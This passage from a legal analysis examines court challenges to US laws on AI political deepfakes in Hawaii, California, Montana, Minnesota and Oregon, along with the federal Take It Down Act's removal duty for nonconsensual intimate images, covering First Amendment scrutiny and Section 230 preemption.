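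The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii barred state officials from enforcing the Act against anyone, including the speakers the Act did not exempt. Hawaii did not appeal, so the injunction stands, and the state agreed to pay more than $118,000 in the plaintiffs' legal fees, according to a release by their lawyers in Hawai'i Free Press' *Case closed* (2026).

### California's AB 2839

California's AB 2839 covered more subjects than Hawaii's law and gave broadcasters less protection. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2024 with a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label deepfakes. Newsom said the state had to ensure AI did not "undermine the public's trust through disinformation" (The Washington Times, 2025). Christopher Kohls, who had made the Harris parody that Musk reposted, sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) from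 Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him. The Babylon Bee and a blogger, Kelly Chang Rickert, joined later.

The law applied to digitally altered audio or video that a reasonable person would take for an authentic record. It covered fakes of candidates and elected officials that were "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or prospects. It also covered fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received such a fake could sue, even if it was a repost.

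Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California described how the rules varied by speaker in his *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). Candidates could publish deceptive media of themselves, and broadcasters could air it, if they added a disclaimer. Broadcasters and websites did not have to pay damages. Satirists could also use a disclaimer, but it had to be so large that it would have filled the screen in many videos. Everyone else was forbidden to distribute the material.

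Mendez found that AB 2839 discriminated by content and speaker, as Park later found of Hawaii's Act 191, and also by viewpoint. AB 2839 punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, so it would have allowed a fake video of a mayor rescuing a child but not one of the mayor kicking a dog. Act 191's wording did not discriminate in this way, because it covered any media that might change votes, but Park thought that in practice only unflattering fakes would lead to lawsuits. The viewpoint finding hurt California's case more than the speaker finding did, because it defeated the state's argument that the law should survive if most of its applications were lawful. Mendez answered that no number of lawful applications can rescue a law that favours one viewpoint.

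He accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections but held that it had not tried less restrictive means first. His list of alternatives resembles Park's but adds Community Notes, the crowd-sourced corrections that appear beneath posts on X, and Grok, X's chatbot. Both work online, so the same fake in a television ad would have no note beneath it, though a rival campaign could buy time to reply. California might have had a better argument for restricting television ads than for restricting posts on X, yet its law treated broadcasters more leniently.

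The differences between speakers mattered most at the end of the opinion, when California asked Mendez to save part of the law by deleting the rule on the size of the satire disclaimer. He refused because the remaining law would have required labels on jokes but not on fakes meant to deceive. He also declined to save a separate rule for audio that candidates make of themselves. He wrote that both rules singled out certain speakers instead of requiring labels on deceptive media generally. He objected here to the treatment of satirists and candidates, and said nothing comparable about broadcasters. A general labelling duty would avoid this objection, but he also held that laws compelling people to label noncommercial speech must pass strict scrutiny.

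The law was also too vague. When Mendez asked whether it covered Kohls's video, the state's lawyer would not take a position. But Newsom had said that the video should be illegal and, when he signed the two laws, that he had just made it so, according to X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026).

Unlike Park's order, Mendez's protects only the three plaintiffs. In theory, California could still enforce AB 2839 against another satirist, who would have Mendez's opinion as a strong defence but no injunction. The state's appeal, filed in September 2025, concerns AB 2655. In Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), filed in that appeal in March, the plaintiffs' lawyers said they knew of no related case before the same court. California therefore appears not to have appealed the ruling on AB 2839.

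### The states' defence of these laws

Both states argued that deepfakes do harm that later corrections cannot undo. Their experts described political deepfakes as "sticky" and said they spread too quickly for fact-checkers. Studies also suggested that deepfakes can confuse voters, reduce their trust in news and make them less likely to vote. California pointed to the fake Biden call in New Hampshire, which left voters two days to learn the truth. The states also stressed that their laws were limited, California's to media posing as an authentic record and Hawaii's to reckless distribution.

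California compared the disclaimer to the notice that says who paid for a campaign ad, which courts review less strictly. That comparison would help California if the law covered only ads. It is weak for Kohls, because a large notice that a joke is fake may spoil the joke in a way that naming who paid for it does not. EPIC, a privacy group, supported California and compared AB 2839 to bans on impersonating officials and on using someone's likeness without permission, but conceded that it "sweeps more broadly".

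The plaintiffs' experts argued that deepfakes are not a special danger because written lies also persuade people and spread quickly. Alliance Defending Freedom's brief on AB 2655 cites evidence that the persuasive advantage of deepfakes is "modest, at best". The field is young, as California's expert acknowledged, so this evidence gives more reason to doubt the harm than to rule it out. Under strict scrutiny, that doubt counts against the state. Both judges also put the burden on the states to show that fact-checking would not work as well as a ban, which is difficult for a state that has never tried fact-checking.

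Wiley attributes both defeats to the lack of an exemption for satire, and Clay Calvert, a First Amendment scholar, praises the Hawaii ruling for protecting satirists. But Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, also rightly names narrow tailoring as a separate lesson. An exemption for satire would have removed the plaintiffs' best examples, but voter education and defamation law would still have been available as alternatives for dealing with serious fakes.

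Mendez suggested narrower laws. A state could punish false statements about the time, place or manner of voting, or speech that actually causes voter intimidation or interference. It could also limit lawsuits to candidates harmed by unprotected false speech. The fake Biden call might fall under such a law, because it was meant to keep people from voting. An ad like the NRSC's, with real posts and an invented "So true", probably would not.

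A state could similarly narrow its exemption for broadcasters, excusing a station or local cable system only for candidates' ads that federal law forbids it to edit. The state could then answer the charge of favouritism, and outside groups' ads would face the same rule on television as online. But it would still have to show that the rule itself was necessary, which Hawaii and California both failed to do.

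## State election laws that cover every medium: Minnesota and Montana

Montana and Minnesota forbid certain political deepfakes in any medium, whereas Hawaii and California gave broadcasters easier terms than people who posted online. Montana's law explicitly covers print, but a federal judge ruled against it in September 2026. Minnesota's law remains in force, and no court has yet decided whether it is constitutional.

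### What Montana's SB 25 requires

The Montana Legislature's *SB 25* (2025) defines a deepfake as AI-generated or digitally manipulated media that depicts a candidate or party and is meant to damage their reputation or "otherwise deceive a voter". It must also either appear to a reasonable person to show someone saying or doing something that never happened, or leave a fundamentally different impression from the unaltered original. Sitting officeholders count as candidates. The definition excludes minor AI edits that do not change the meaning, but it includes AI-generated text. A false quotation could therefore be a deepfake if a campaign got it from a chatbot, but not if a staff member wrote it.

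The ban applies within 60 days of the start of voting, which in Montana comes weeks before election day because of absentee ballots. During that period, nobody "working in an official election capacity" may pay for or sponsor an election message that they know, or should know, is a deepfake of a candidate or party on the ballot. The Act does not define an official election capacity. It probably allows a retired teacher to make a deepfake for fun and post it on Facebook. This gap depends on payment and role, but in practice it mostly affects online content, because publishing online is free.

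A sponsor can avoid the ban by adding a sentence stating that artificial intelligence has significantly edited the material and that it shows speech or conduct that "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". The format varies by medium:

- in print, bold type of at least 12 points;
- in video, text that is readable throughout and fills at least four percent of the picture's height;
- online, text that people can see without clicking on anything;
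- in audio, at least eight seconds of clear speech at the beginning or the end.

The burden differs greatly by medium. Eight seconds is more than a quarter of a thirty-second radio ad, while a flyer loses a line or two. In a recorded phone call, the sponsor can put the sentence at the end, after many people have hung up.

Only the sponsor is responsible for the label. Stations, cable and satellite companies, streaming services and websites are exempt when someone pays them to run a deepfake, and online services are exempt for content that others supply. News programmes may show a deepfake if they make clear that it may not be genuine. Satire and parody are exempt, though the Act does not define them. If a candidate buys television time for an unlabelled deepfake of a rival, the candidate breaks the law, but the station does not. Federal law forbids the station to edit the ad, so the exemption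 avoids the conflict that Oxenford, the broadcasters' lawyer, saw in other state laws. It also treats Netflix and a local station alike.

Penalties rise with each violation that Montana's Commissioner of Political Practices finds. The first brings a civil fine, the second a misdemeanour prosecution with up to six months in jail, and the third a felony prosecution with up to two years in prison. Candidates can also sue, and judges must give their cases priority, but they must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence.

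### Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen

The first people to challenge the Act in court had sent their material by mail. Before the 2026 primary, Accountability in State Government, a political committee whose treasurer, Dan Bartel, is a former Republican state legislator, mailed voters flyers attacking candidates' records. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes two flyers in which AI was used to add pride flags and preferred-pronoun pins to pictures of candidates, as symbols of bills they had supported. A third showed a candidate who had voted to raise the gas tax holding a pump that spewed banknotes, with the price given as "Arm" and "Leg".

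Three candidates complained to the commissioner, Chris Gallus, who told the committee he was investigating and set a deadline for its response, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. The committee and Bartel sued on May 6. In August, just before a hearing, Gallus accepted that the flyers were satire and promised to dismiss the complaints, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client’s AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire*. Judge Susan Watters found that this did not end the case, because Bartel wanted to run more ads before the November election and his fear of enforcement was legitimate given the complaints from the primary and Gallus's own actions (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*).

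On September 16 Watters found that the Act restricted speech by both content and viewpoint, and granted a preliminary injunction. The content finding follows easily from the definition, which depends on what a flyer shows. The plaintiffs had argued that the Act discriminated by viewpoint because it would allow a fake image of President Trump praying but not one of him in a fascist's uniform.

The Act's wording complicates the plaintiffs' argument, since a flattering fake could "otherwise deceive a voter". Even so, a realistic attack breaks the law if its sponsor meant to hurt the candidate's reputation, whereas for a flattering fake the state would have to prove an intent to deceive.

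Watters agreed that Montana had a compelling interest in protecting elections but held that the Act was not narrowly tailored to that interest. The plaintiffs had pointed to less restrictive options, including rebuttals by the candidates, defamation suits, voter education and an existing Montana law against using force, threats or undue influence to interfere with voting. They also quoted the bill's sponsor, Senator Ellis, who had told a committee that she had "not heard of deepfakes being used in Montana". A legislature may reasonably act before a harm occurs, but strict scrutiny requires it to show that the harm is more than speculative.

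SB 25 was milder in several respects than the laws that failed in Hawaii and California. It covered only sponsored messages, ignored small edits and exempted satire. The law firm Wiley thought the lack of such limits had hurt the other two laws. But SB 25 punished carelessness, while Hawaii's law required at least recklessness. The satire exemption did little for Bartel, because Gallus opened his investigation in April and did not concede that the exemption applied until August, after the primary. Because the Act did not define satire, a committee could not rely on the exemption until an official agreed that it applied.

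The label did not save the Act either. The plaintiffs objected that it compelled them to speak, and that objection is stronger against Montana's wording than against the FCC's proposed notice, which disclosed only that a message contained AI-generated information. A reader who saw the label "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful" on a picture of a petrol pump spraying money might conclude that the candidate had never voted for the tax, even though nobody would take the picture literally.

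The injunction protects only Bartel and his committee. Watters cited *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court limited federal judges' power to protect people who are not parties to a case. Another committee that mailed the same flyer without the label could still face a complaint, whereas Hawaii may not enforce its law against anyone. The ruling is also provisional, because Watters found only that the law is likely unconstitutional (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026) and could still change her mind at the end of the case.

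### Minnesota's ban on realistic fakes

Minnesota's law, which dates from May 2023, covers far more people than Montana's. Chief Judge Colloton (2026), in *Kohls v. Ellison*, set out its terms for the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota. A deepfake there is any recording, photograph or other "technological representation of speech or conduct" so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it. As enacted, the law made it a crime to spread one, or to agree to, for anyone who knew or should have known what it was, if three conditions were met:

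- it went out within 90 days before an election;
- the person depicted had not consented;
- the person spreading it intended to injure a candidate or influence the result.

In 2024 the legislature extended the law to cover the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and the period after absentee voting starts. It also required a state or local candidate who breaks the law to forfeit the nomination or office.

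The ban applies regardless of payment or channel. It can cover a volunteer who reposts a clip on X as well as a consultant who buys airtime. Oxenford's April 2024 comparison of state laws found no exemption for media companies in the ban, so a station required to air a candidate's fake of an opponent would have to rely on the intent requirement or on federal law. *WDAY*, the 1959 decision that freed stations from libel suits over candidates' remarks, would probably protect the station.

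Minnesota's consent condition could raise the same viewpoint problem as Montana's definition, because a candidate will consent to a video that flatters her and refuse consent to one that makes her look bad. Minnesota can answer that its law also covers a flattering video that a supporter makes without asking her. No judge has ruled on this question.

Christopher Kohls, whose Harris parody had already led to the California case, sued in September 2024 with Mary Franson, a Minnesota state representative. Kohls had labelled his video a parody on YouTube, while Franson had shared Elon Musk's copy on X without a label. In February 2026 the appeals court held that Kohls could not sue, because viewers who see the word "parody" would not take the video for real and the law therefore did not cover it. Franson could sue because her unlabelled post was arguably a crime; a sitting governor and senator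 had apparently believed the video was realistic. But the court refused her an injunction against the law, which she had voted for, because she had waited more than sixteen months to ask for one. It did not consider whether the law was constitutional.

Kohls's lawyers asked the full court to rehear the case. Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the word "parody" was in the video's title, not in the video, and that under the statute only the material's realism matters. The objection shows a practical weakness in the panel's reading, since copying a video file does not copy its YouTube title. The same video was therefore lawful on Kohls's page and arguably criminal on Franson's.

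The court denied rehearing, and the case is on hold for possible coordination with a similar suit by X Corp., according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). If the case reaches strict scrutiny, Minnesota will need evidence that free speech cannot counteract deepfakes, but the judge struck out one of its two expert statements on this point. The expert, Jeff Hancock, had used ChatGPT in drafting the statement and cited an article that does not exist.

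X Corp. argues that Minnesota's law violates the First Amendment and conflicts with Section 230. In July 2025 the trial judge paused the constitutional claims and let the Section 230 claim go ahead, as internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) explains. That December she refused X an early ruling because X had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*. X then amended its complaint. In September 2026, more than three years after the law passed, Minnesota's attorney general asked the judge to dismiss the amended complaint too, arguing that X still faced no credible threat of prosecution, Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports.

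### Oregon's first investigations

Oregon's SB 1571 has required labels on AI campaign material since 2024, but its first test came in 2026. *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026) describes two investigations that were open in July. One concerns Jonathan Lockwood, who lost a Republican primary for Congress in May and had posted unlabelled AI videos on Facebook. In one video, Governor Tina Kotek has glowing red eyes, Representative Janelle Bynum has claws, and the two threaten children in a Satanic ritual. A Democratic candidate from another district asked for the investigation. If a judge finds a violation, Lockwood could have to pay up to $10,000.

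Oregon requires a label only if the scene did not occur and a reasonable person would believe that the material shows a real individual. Lockwood has a good argument that nobody would believe the claws were real, and the law exempts satire. He would have a harder time defending a plain, lifelike video of Bynum saying something she never said. The same test would apply if he had bought television time. It is most lenient toward the crudest fakes, which are the least likely to mislead anyone.

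The other investigation concerns whether a candidate for a county commission used AI-generated images of herself. Oregon's definition, as VanderHart quotes it, applies whether the material helps or hurts a candidate, so the state has a better answer to a charge of viewpoint discrimination than Montana had, although the law would still be content-based. The drawback is that officials spend time on a candidate's pictures of herself.

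### Problems that remain when a law covers every channel

Some defects in these laws come from the distribution medium, and careful drafting can fix a few of them. Montana removed the conflict with the no-censorship rule by making the sponsor liable, not the station. It could make its label fairer by allowing a shorter sentence on radio. Minnesota could specify whether a label has to be inside the video, where it would remain when the video is copied to another site. States cannot settle the Section 230 dispute. If X is right, a law written for every medium will still not bind social networks for what their users post, although it could bind the users.

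The law's main defect is the same in print and online. *Knudsen* concerned flyers, which need no licence, carry no equal-time duty and have no connection with Section 230. If Montana deleted every exemption and applied its law equally to printers, stations and websites, officials would still have to judge what a picture depicted and whether it was real, and the state would still have to explain why rebuttals and defamation suits were not enough.

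Uniform coverage gives a state one advantage in court, since a judge can hardly fault it for allowing on television what it punishes on Facebook. But the plaintiffs in Montana used that kind of argument only to support their main arguments. They discussed the media exemptions and the "official election capacity" limit in a short passage of their brief, after pages on content, viewpoint and alternatives. Removing the exemptions would also have made the Act cover more speech, which makes narrow tailoring harder to prove.

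Laws that cover every medium also leave the complaint process open to abuse. In Montana and Oregon, political opponents started the investigations. The plaintiffs' brief quotes an earlier appeals court decision on Minnesota's ban on false campaign statements, which warned that people can time complaints to distract a whole campaign. Whether it used a flyer or a television ad, a committee that receives an official letter a few weeks before the vote has to hire a lawyer, even if the commissioner later drops the matter.

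### A narrower law for every channel

A narrower law seems most likely to survive a court challenge if it targets lies about how to vote. Judge Mendez suggested such a law in the California case, and the Montana plaintiffs accept in their brief that one "might pose fewer problems". The Supreme Court wrote in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that it did not doubt states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.

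Minnesota already has a law of this kind. Within 60 days of an election, it bars people from transmitting information "by any means" if they know it is materially false and intend to use it to stop someone from voting. A group challenged the law because it wants to say that felons can't vote until they complete their sentences, including any supervised release. The group says the state constitution requires this, but a state statute lets felons vote once they leave prison. In August 2026, the appeals court that had ruled on Kohls held in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison* (Stras, 2026) that the First Amendment protects the group's statements, right or wrong, and disagreed with the trial judge who had refused an injunction.

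Stras's reasoning applies to more than statements about felons voting. He held that false statements about voting are not a historic category of unprotected speech, as fraud and defamation are. Fraud requires that somebody believed the lie and was harmed by acting on it, while Minnesota's law depended only on the speaker's knowledge and intent. He read the *Mansky* sentence to mean that a state may ban misleading messages about voting when the ban otherwise satisfies the First Amendment. The ruling binds courts in Minnesota but not in Montana, Oregon, California or Hawaii, which are in a different federal circuit.

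A state could respond by making it an offence to knowingly imitate an election official or candidate, in any medium, to give a false date, place or rule for voting, but only if a voter relies on it and loses the chance to vote. This would look much more like fraud and would be hard to call viewpoint-based. However, it would apply too late to stop the fake. After a call like the one in Biden's voice, prosecutors could check official records to see who had not voted, but they would need witnesses to say that the call was the reason.

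A state could instead leave out the reliance requirement, as Minnesota did, and defend the law under strict scrutiny. It would have a better chance of winning a case about a cloned voice of the county clerk announcing the wrong polling day than Minnesota had in a case about a disputed reading of its constitution. The fake announcement expresses no honest opinion that needs protection, and a correction may not reach voters before the polls close.

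The rulings leave less room for laws against fakes that damage a candidate's reputation. A law could let candidates sue over a realistic fake that meets the usual test for defaming a public figure. This would add little to defamation law except speed, which Montana already provides by giving such cases priority. A judge who orders an ad off the air before deciding whether it is false may silence lawful speech in the last week of a campaign, so a quick final judgment would be safer than a quick temporary ban. Bartel's flags and pronoun pins would stay legal under such a law, on a flyer or on television, because they exaggerate positions the candidates had taken.

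A legislature that wants to require a general label needs better evidence than Montana had in 2025. It could now cite the Wesleyan Media Project's count of AI ads, most of which carried no disclosure. It would still have to show that some of those ads misled voters and that rebuttals did not undo the damage, and the count does not measure either.

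## Orders to take deepfakes down: California's AB 2655 and the federal Take It Down Act

Because fining the person who made a deepfake does not remove it from the internet, two laws put duties on the online services where deepfakes appear. California's AB 2655, the 2024 companion to AB 2839, required large platforms to remove or label fakes about elections. The federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, requires platforms to remove sexual images published without the consent of the person shown. A judge has blocked the California law, while the FTC has enforced the federal one since May 2026.

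### What AB 2655 required

The law covered websites, apps, search engines and advertising networks with at least a million users in California over the previous year. Like AB 2839, it applied to digitally altered media that a reasonable person would wrongly take for an authentic record. Minor edits did not count, and satire and parody were exempt, though the law defined neither. X Corp., which challenged the law, explains in its appeal brief that platforms had to remove three kinds of fake after a user reported them:

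- a candidate doing or saying something that never happened, if this was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or prospects;
- an election official doing or saying something false in the course of official duties, if this was reasonably likely to undermine confidence in a result;
- an elected official doing or saying something false that influenced a California election, if it was likely to have the same effect on confidence.

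The removal duty ran from 120 days before an election until election day, and for some material until 60 days afterwards. Platforms had to label the same kinds of fake from six months before the election until the removal period began. They also had to label some fakes in political ads that the removal duty did not cover.

Suppose a fake video showed a candidate for state treasurer confessing to theft, and she reported it to YouTube at noon on a Monday in October. YouTube would have had to tell her its decision by the end of Tuesday. If it knew the video met the definition, or recklessly ignored signs that it did, it would have had to remove the video by noon on Thursday. It would then have had to look for "substantially similar" copies and remove them without waiting for another report.

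If YouTube missed a deadline, or the candidate disagreed with its decision, she could ask a judge to order the removal. State and local prosecutors could do the same. The law did not provide for damages, but it gave the person who posted the video no way to challenge a wrong removal, so a cautious company would have removed anything doubtful.

X argued that it could not make these decisions accurately at its scale. It received about 224 million user reports in the first half of 2024, and its reviewers would have had to know what each candidate had and had not said. Before the law passed, a California Assembly committee had acknowledged that such judgments would be harder for a platform handling many posts than for a court handling one case.

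AB 2655 applied only online. If an opponent had bought television time for the fake confession, the station would have had no duty to remove it, and AB 2839 would have let the station air it with a disclaimer.

### The ruling that Section 230 overrides the law

On August 5, 2025, Judge Mendez, who also decided the AB 2839 case, ruled from the bench that Section 230 preempts all of AB 2655. California accepted that X and the video platform Rumble provided online services and that their users supplied the videos, so the only dispute was whether AB 2655 treated the companies as publishers.

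Mendez held that AB 2655 treated platforms as publishers. A publisher reviews and edits material and decides whether to print or withdraw it, and removing a reported video is a decision to withdraw it. Mendez compared adding a label to editing, because a label changes how the post appears. He held that the duty to let users report fakes also treated platforms as publishers, because the reports existed only to bring about removal or labelling.

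The judge also relied on a less familiar part of Section 230, which protects services from liability for giving users the technical means to restrict objectionable material. Under AB 2655, the state could have sued a platform because it considered the platform's reporting tool inadequate. The Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) reported that he refused to save any part of the law, saying "the entire statute is preempted".

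The *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), issued by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, shields only X and Rumble from enforcement of the law. But California settled with the remaining plaintiffs by agreeing not to enforce AB 2655 against any service that Section 230 protects. Judge Mendez did not decide whether AB 2655 also violated the First Amendment, although he struck down AB 2839 on that ground the same month.

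The ruling cannot have surprised the legislature. Its Senate Judiciary Committee had predicted that the bill would "likely" face a challenge under Section 230.

### California's appeal

In January 2026, California asked the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit to revive AB 2655 in *Babylon Bee v. Bonta*. Its main argument relies on a distinction in libel law. A newspaper that prints a libel is liable as its publisher, whereas a bookshop that sells one is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what the book contained. California says that Section 230 protects online services from laws that treat them like the newspaper but not from laws that treat them like the bookshop, and that AB 2655 was the second kind because it required a report and at least reckless disregard.

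The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, rejected this distinction in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). An anonymous AOL user had posted offensive messages that appeared to come from Kenneth Zeran, and AOL did not remove them despite his repeated complaints. The court reasoned that a bookshop's liability is a kind of publisher's liability, because a service that receives a complaint must decide whether to keep or withdraw the post, as a publisher would. NetChoice (2026), a trade association whose members include X, argues that Congress approved this reading because it later expanded Section 230 and left the reading in place.

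Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question agree with *Zeran*, as does California's Supreme Court. But the Ninth Circuit has never decided it, and Justice Thomas suggested in 2020 that Section 230 might still allow liability for material known to be unlawful. X adds that AB 2655 went beyond the duties of a distributor such as a bookshop because it punished recklessness as well as knowledge. This argument is weak because NetChoice explains in its own brief that distributors could be liable if they merely had reason to know.

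The state also argues that AB 2655 did not treat platforms as publishers because they had to remove any fake that met the definition and so had no editorial choice. X answers that somebody still had to decide whether a video met the definition, and that Section 230 forbids replacing a publisher's choice with the state's. California's own lawyers had declined to say whether the Harris parody met AB 2839's almost identical definition, so it is hard to see how a moderator could have applied the rule without using judgment.

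California's other two arguments are weaker. The state says that platforms did not have to monitor posts because they acted on reports, but the duty to find similar copies did require some monitoring. The state also says that AB 2655 merely required platforms to obey the law. NetChoice quotes a Texas federal judge who answered a similar argument by saying that a state could then order websites to remove defamatory posts, and Section 230 would mean nothing.

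The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, warned that a victory for California would invite fifty competing state codes for online speech. Complying with them all would be a serious burden for a small forum, though less of one for a company the size of YouTube. Congress could avoid this by passing one national rule.

In a separate brief, the Babylon Bee, Rumble and others argue that AB 2655 violates the First Amendment because California never proved that the targeted content had deceived "a single voter", according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* reports that the state had told Mendez these deepfakes were unprotected lies that caused "specific tangible harms". Even if the Ninth Circuit sided with California on Section 230, it could uphold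 the judgment on free speech grounds or return that question to Mendez, whose view of AB 2839 suggests he would side with the plaintiffs.

The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have heard argument or ruled on the AB 2655 appeal yet. It could also have interpreted Section 230 in August 2026, in a case about the design of Meta's social networks, but it dismissed Meta's appeal as premature, according to EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026). The AB 2655 appeal does not have that problem because Mendez has issued a final judgment.

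### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act creates a criminal offense for individuals and a removal duty for platforms. The offense took effect when the president signed the Act on May 19, 2025, and the removal duty took effect a year later, according to IAPP's *Take It Down Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement*.

The crime consists of using an online service to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person, whether the image is authentic or a "digital forgery". A forgery is an image made or altered with AI or other software that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real one. For forgeries of adults, prosecutors must prove four further things:

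- the person shown did not consent to publication;
- the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting;
- the image is not a matter of public concern;
- the publisher intended to cause harm, or did cause it.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime.

The second part of the Take It Down Act requires a "covered platform" to let people request removal of an image. After a valid request, the platform has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies it knows of. Reed Smith's *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down* (2026) points out that this includes AI-made forgeries. AB 2655 allowed 72 hours but also covered similar copies. Under the federal Act, the victim may have to make a new request if somebody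 crops the image or changes its colours.

The Take It Down Act covers websites, apps and online services that are open to the public and mainly provide a forum for user content. The FTC counts social media, messaging, image and video sharing, and gaming services, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*. The Act also covers sites that regularly publish nonconsensual intimate images, even if they are not forums. It excludes email, internet access providers, and services that consist mainly of material they select themselves, such as Netflix or a newspaper's site with a comment section.

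Victims cannot sue a platform under the Act, but they can complain to the FTC, which can seek civil penalties of $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). FOX LA's *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act* (2026) reported that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to more than a dozen companies, including Meta, TikTok, Discord, Apple and X, a week before the removal duty began. The agency opened a complaint website on May 19 and announced warning letters to a dozen websites the next day, according to Newsroom America.

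In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how to complain if a platform had not acted after 48 hours. The FTC does not appear to have sued a platform under the Act yet. Without a published case, it is hard to judge how strictly the agency will interpret the deadline or what it will accept as a reasonable search for copies.

### Why Section 230 stops the state law and not the federal one

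Section 230 bars liability under "any State or local law that is inconsistent" with it, and only Congress can create an exception, not California. The Take It Down Act's criminal provisions do not need one, since Section 230 never applied to federal crimes.

Whether Section 230 blocks enforcement of the 48-hour duty is less clear, because it also protects platforms against many federal civil claims. In *Doe 1 v. Twitter* (2025), the Ninth Circuit applied it to civil claims based on federal child pornography statutes. The Take It Down Act's removal provisions do not mention Section 230, so a platform facing an FTC penalty could argue that Congress left that protection intact. The argument would probably fail, since it would leave the removal duty with almost no effect, and courts usually let a later, specific statute prevail over an earlier, general one.

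Section 230 applies regardless of what the images show. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had posted nude photographs of her in fake profiles. She asked Yahoo to remove the profiles, and an employee promised to do so, but they stayed up. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her claim that Yahoo had negligently failed to remove them. A state law that copied the Take It Down Act's removal duty word for word would face the same obstacle as AB 2655.

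States still have some room to regulate platforms. The court let Barnes pursue a claim that Yahoo had broken its promise, because that duty came from the promise, not from Yahoo's role as a publisher. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), it let a city regulate bookings on home-rental sites because the sites could comply without changing what users had posted. In *Doe 1*, it allowed a claim that Twitter had failed to report child abuse material promptly to the national clearinghouse for such reports. A state could probably make a platform honour its own published policy on deepfakes if the policy amounted to a binding promise, but it could not require the platform to adopt a policy of removing them.

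### False reports and overremoval

Removal on request lets people suppress lawful material by making false reports. Under the Take It Down Act, a request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a statement of good-faith belief that the person did not consent, and contact details. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* page lists the same four items. Anyone with a grudge against an adult performer could supply them. The FTC has also urged platforms to accept requests from people without accounts, according to the National Law Review. This helps victims who have never used the site, but it makes false reports harder to trace.

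Digital rights groups raised the problem before the Act passed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that small services would have too little time to check a claim and would remove the image, and that larger ones would rely on automated filters. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against the publication of intimate images without consent, supported the criminal provision but opposed the removal duty. It feared false complaints and selective enforcement, in which a platform friendly to the administration could ignore real victims. President Trump added to these concerns in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the bill for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online.

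Copyright law also has a removal procedure, but it lets people contest a removal and sue anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material infringes. The Take It Down Act contains neither safeguard. It does protect a platform that removes an image in good faith, even if the image later turns out to be lawful. Like AB 2655, it therefore makes leaving something up riskier for platforms than taking it down. Mistakes are common even with copyright's safeguards. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, whose 2017 study NetChoice cites against AB 2655, questioned the validity of roughly three in ten automated requests they sampled.

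The Take It Down Act's sponsors, Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, presented it as narrowly drawn, noting that a computer-generated image must look real to a reasonable person. Another argument for the Act is that a moderator can see whether a picture shows a naked person, but cannot tell from a video whether a candidate for treasurer ever confessed to theft. The moderator cannot tell from the picture whether the person consented, though, and has to take the requester's word for it. The harm from an error also differs. If a platform wrongly removes a consensual nude picture, its owner may lose income or an audience, but if it wrongly removes a political video in October, voters may not see it until after the election. If a victim had to wait weeks for a hearing, strangers could keep copying the image in the meantime.

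Congress could reduce false reports without lengthening the deadline by letting the person who posted an image contest its removal afterwards and by penalising false requests. The penalty would have to apply only to deliberate lies, because otherwise victims might worry about being sued by their abusers.

### Why the subject matter changes the free speech analysis

Both laws depend on what an image shows, so both are content-based. But courts have been much more willing to uphold laws against publishing intimate images than laws against political deepfakes. The highest courts of Vermont, Illinois, Minnesota and Indiana have upheld state laws that make publishing intimate images a crime. Illinois's court used intermediate scrutiny, partly because the images concerned private matters, and the Supreme Court has said that speech on such matters often receives less protection. The other three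 courts upheld their states' laws even under strict scrutiny.

The difference comes mainly from the alternatives to removal. Judges Mendez and Park thought that rebuttals and fact-checking could answer a political fake, because a candidate can show what she really said. A woman whose classmates are sharing a fake nude image of her gains little by announcing that it is fake, because many of them may already know that, and the image humiliates her even if nobody believes it is real.

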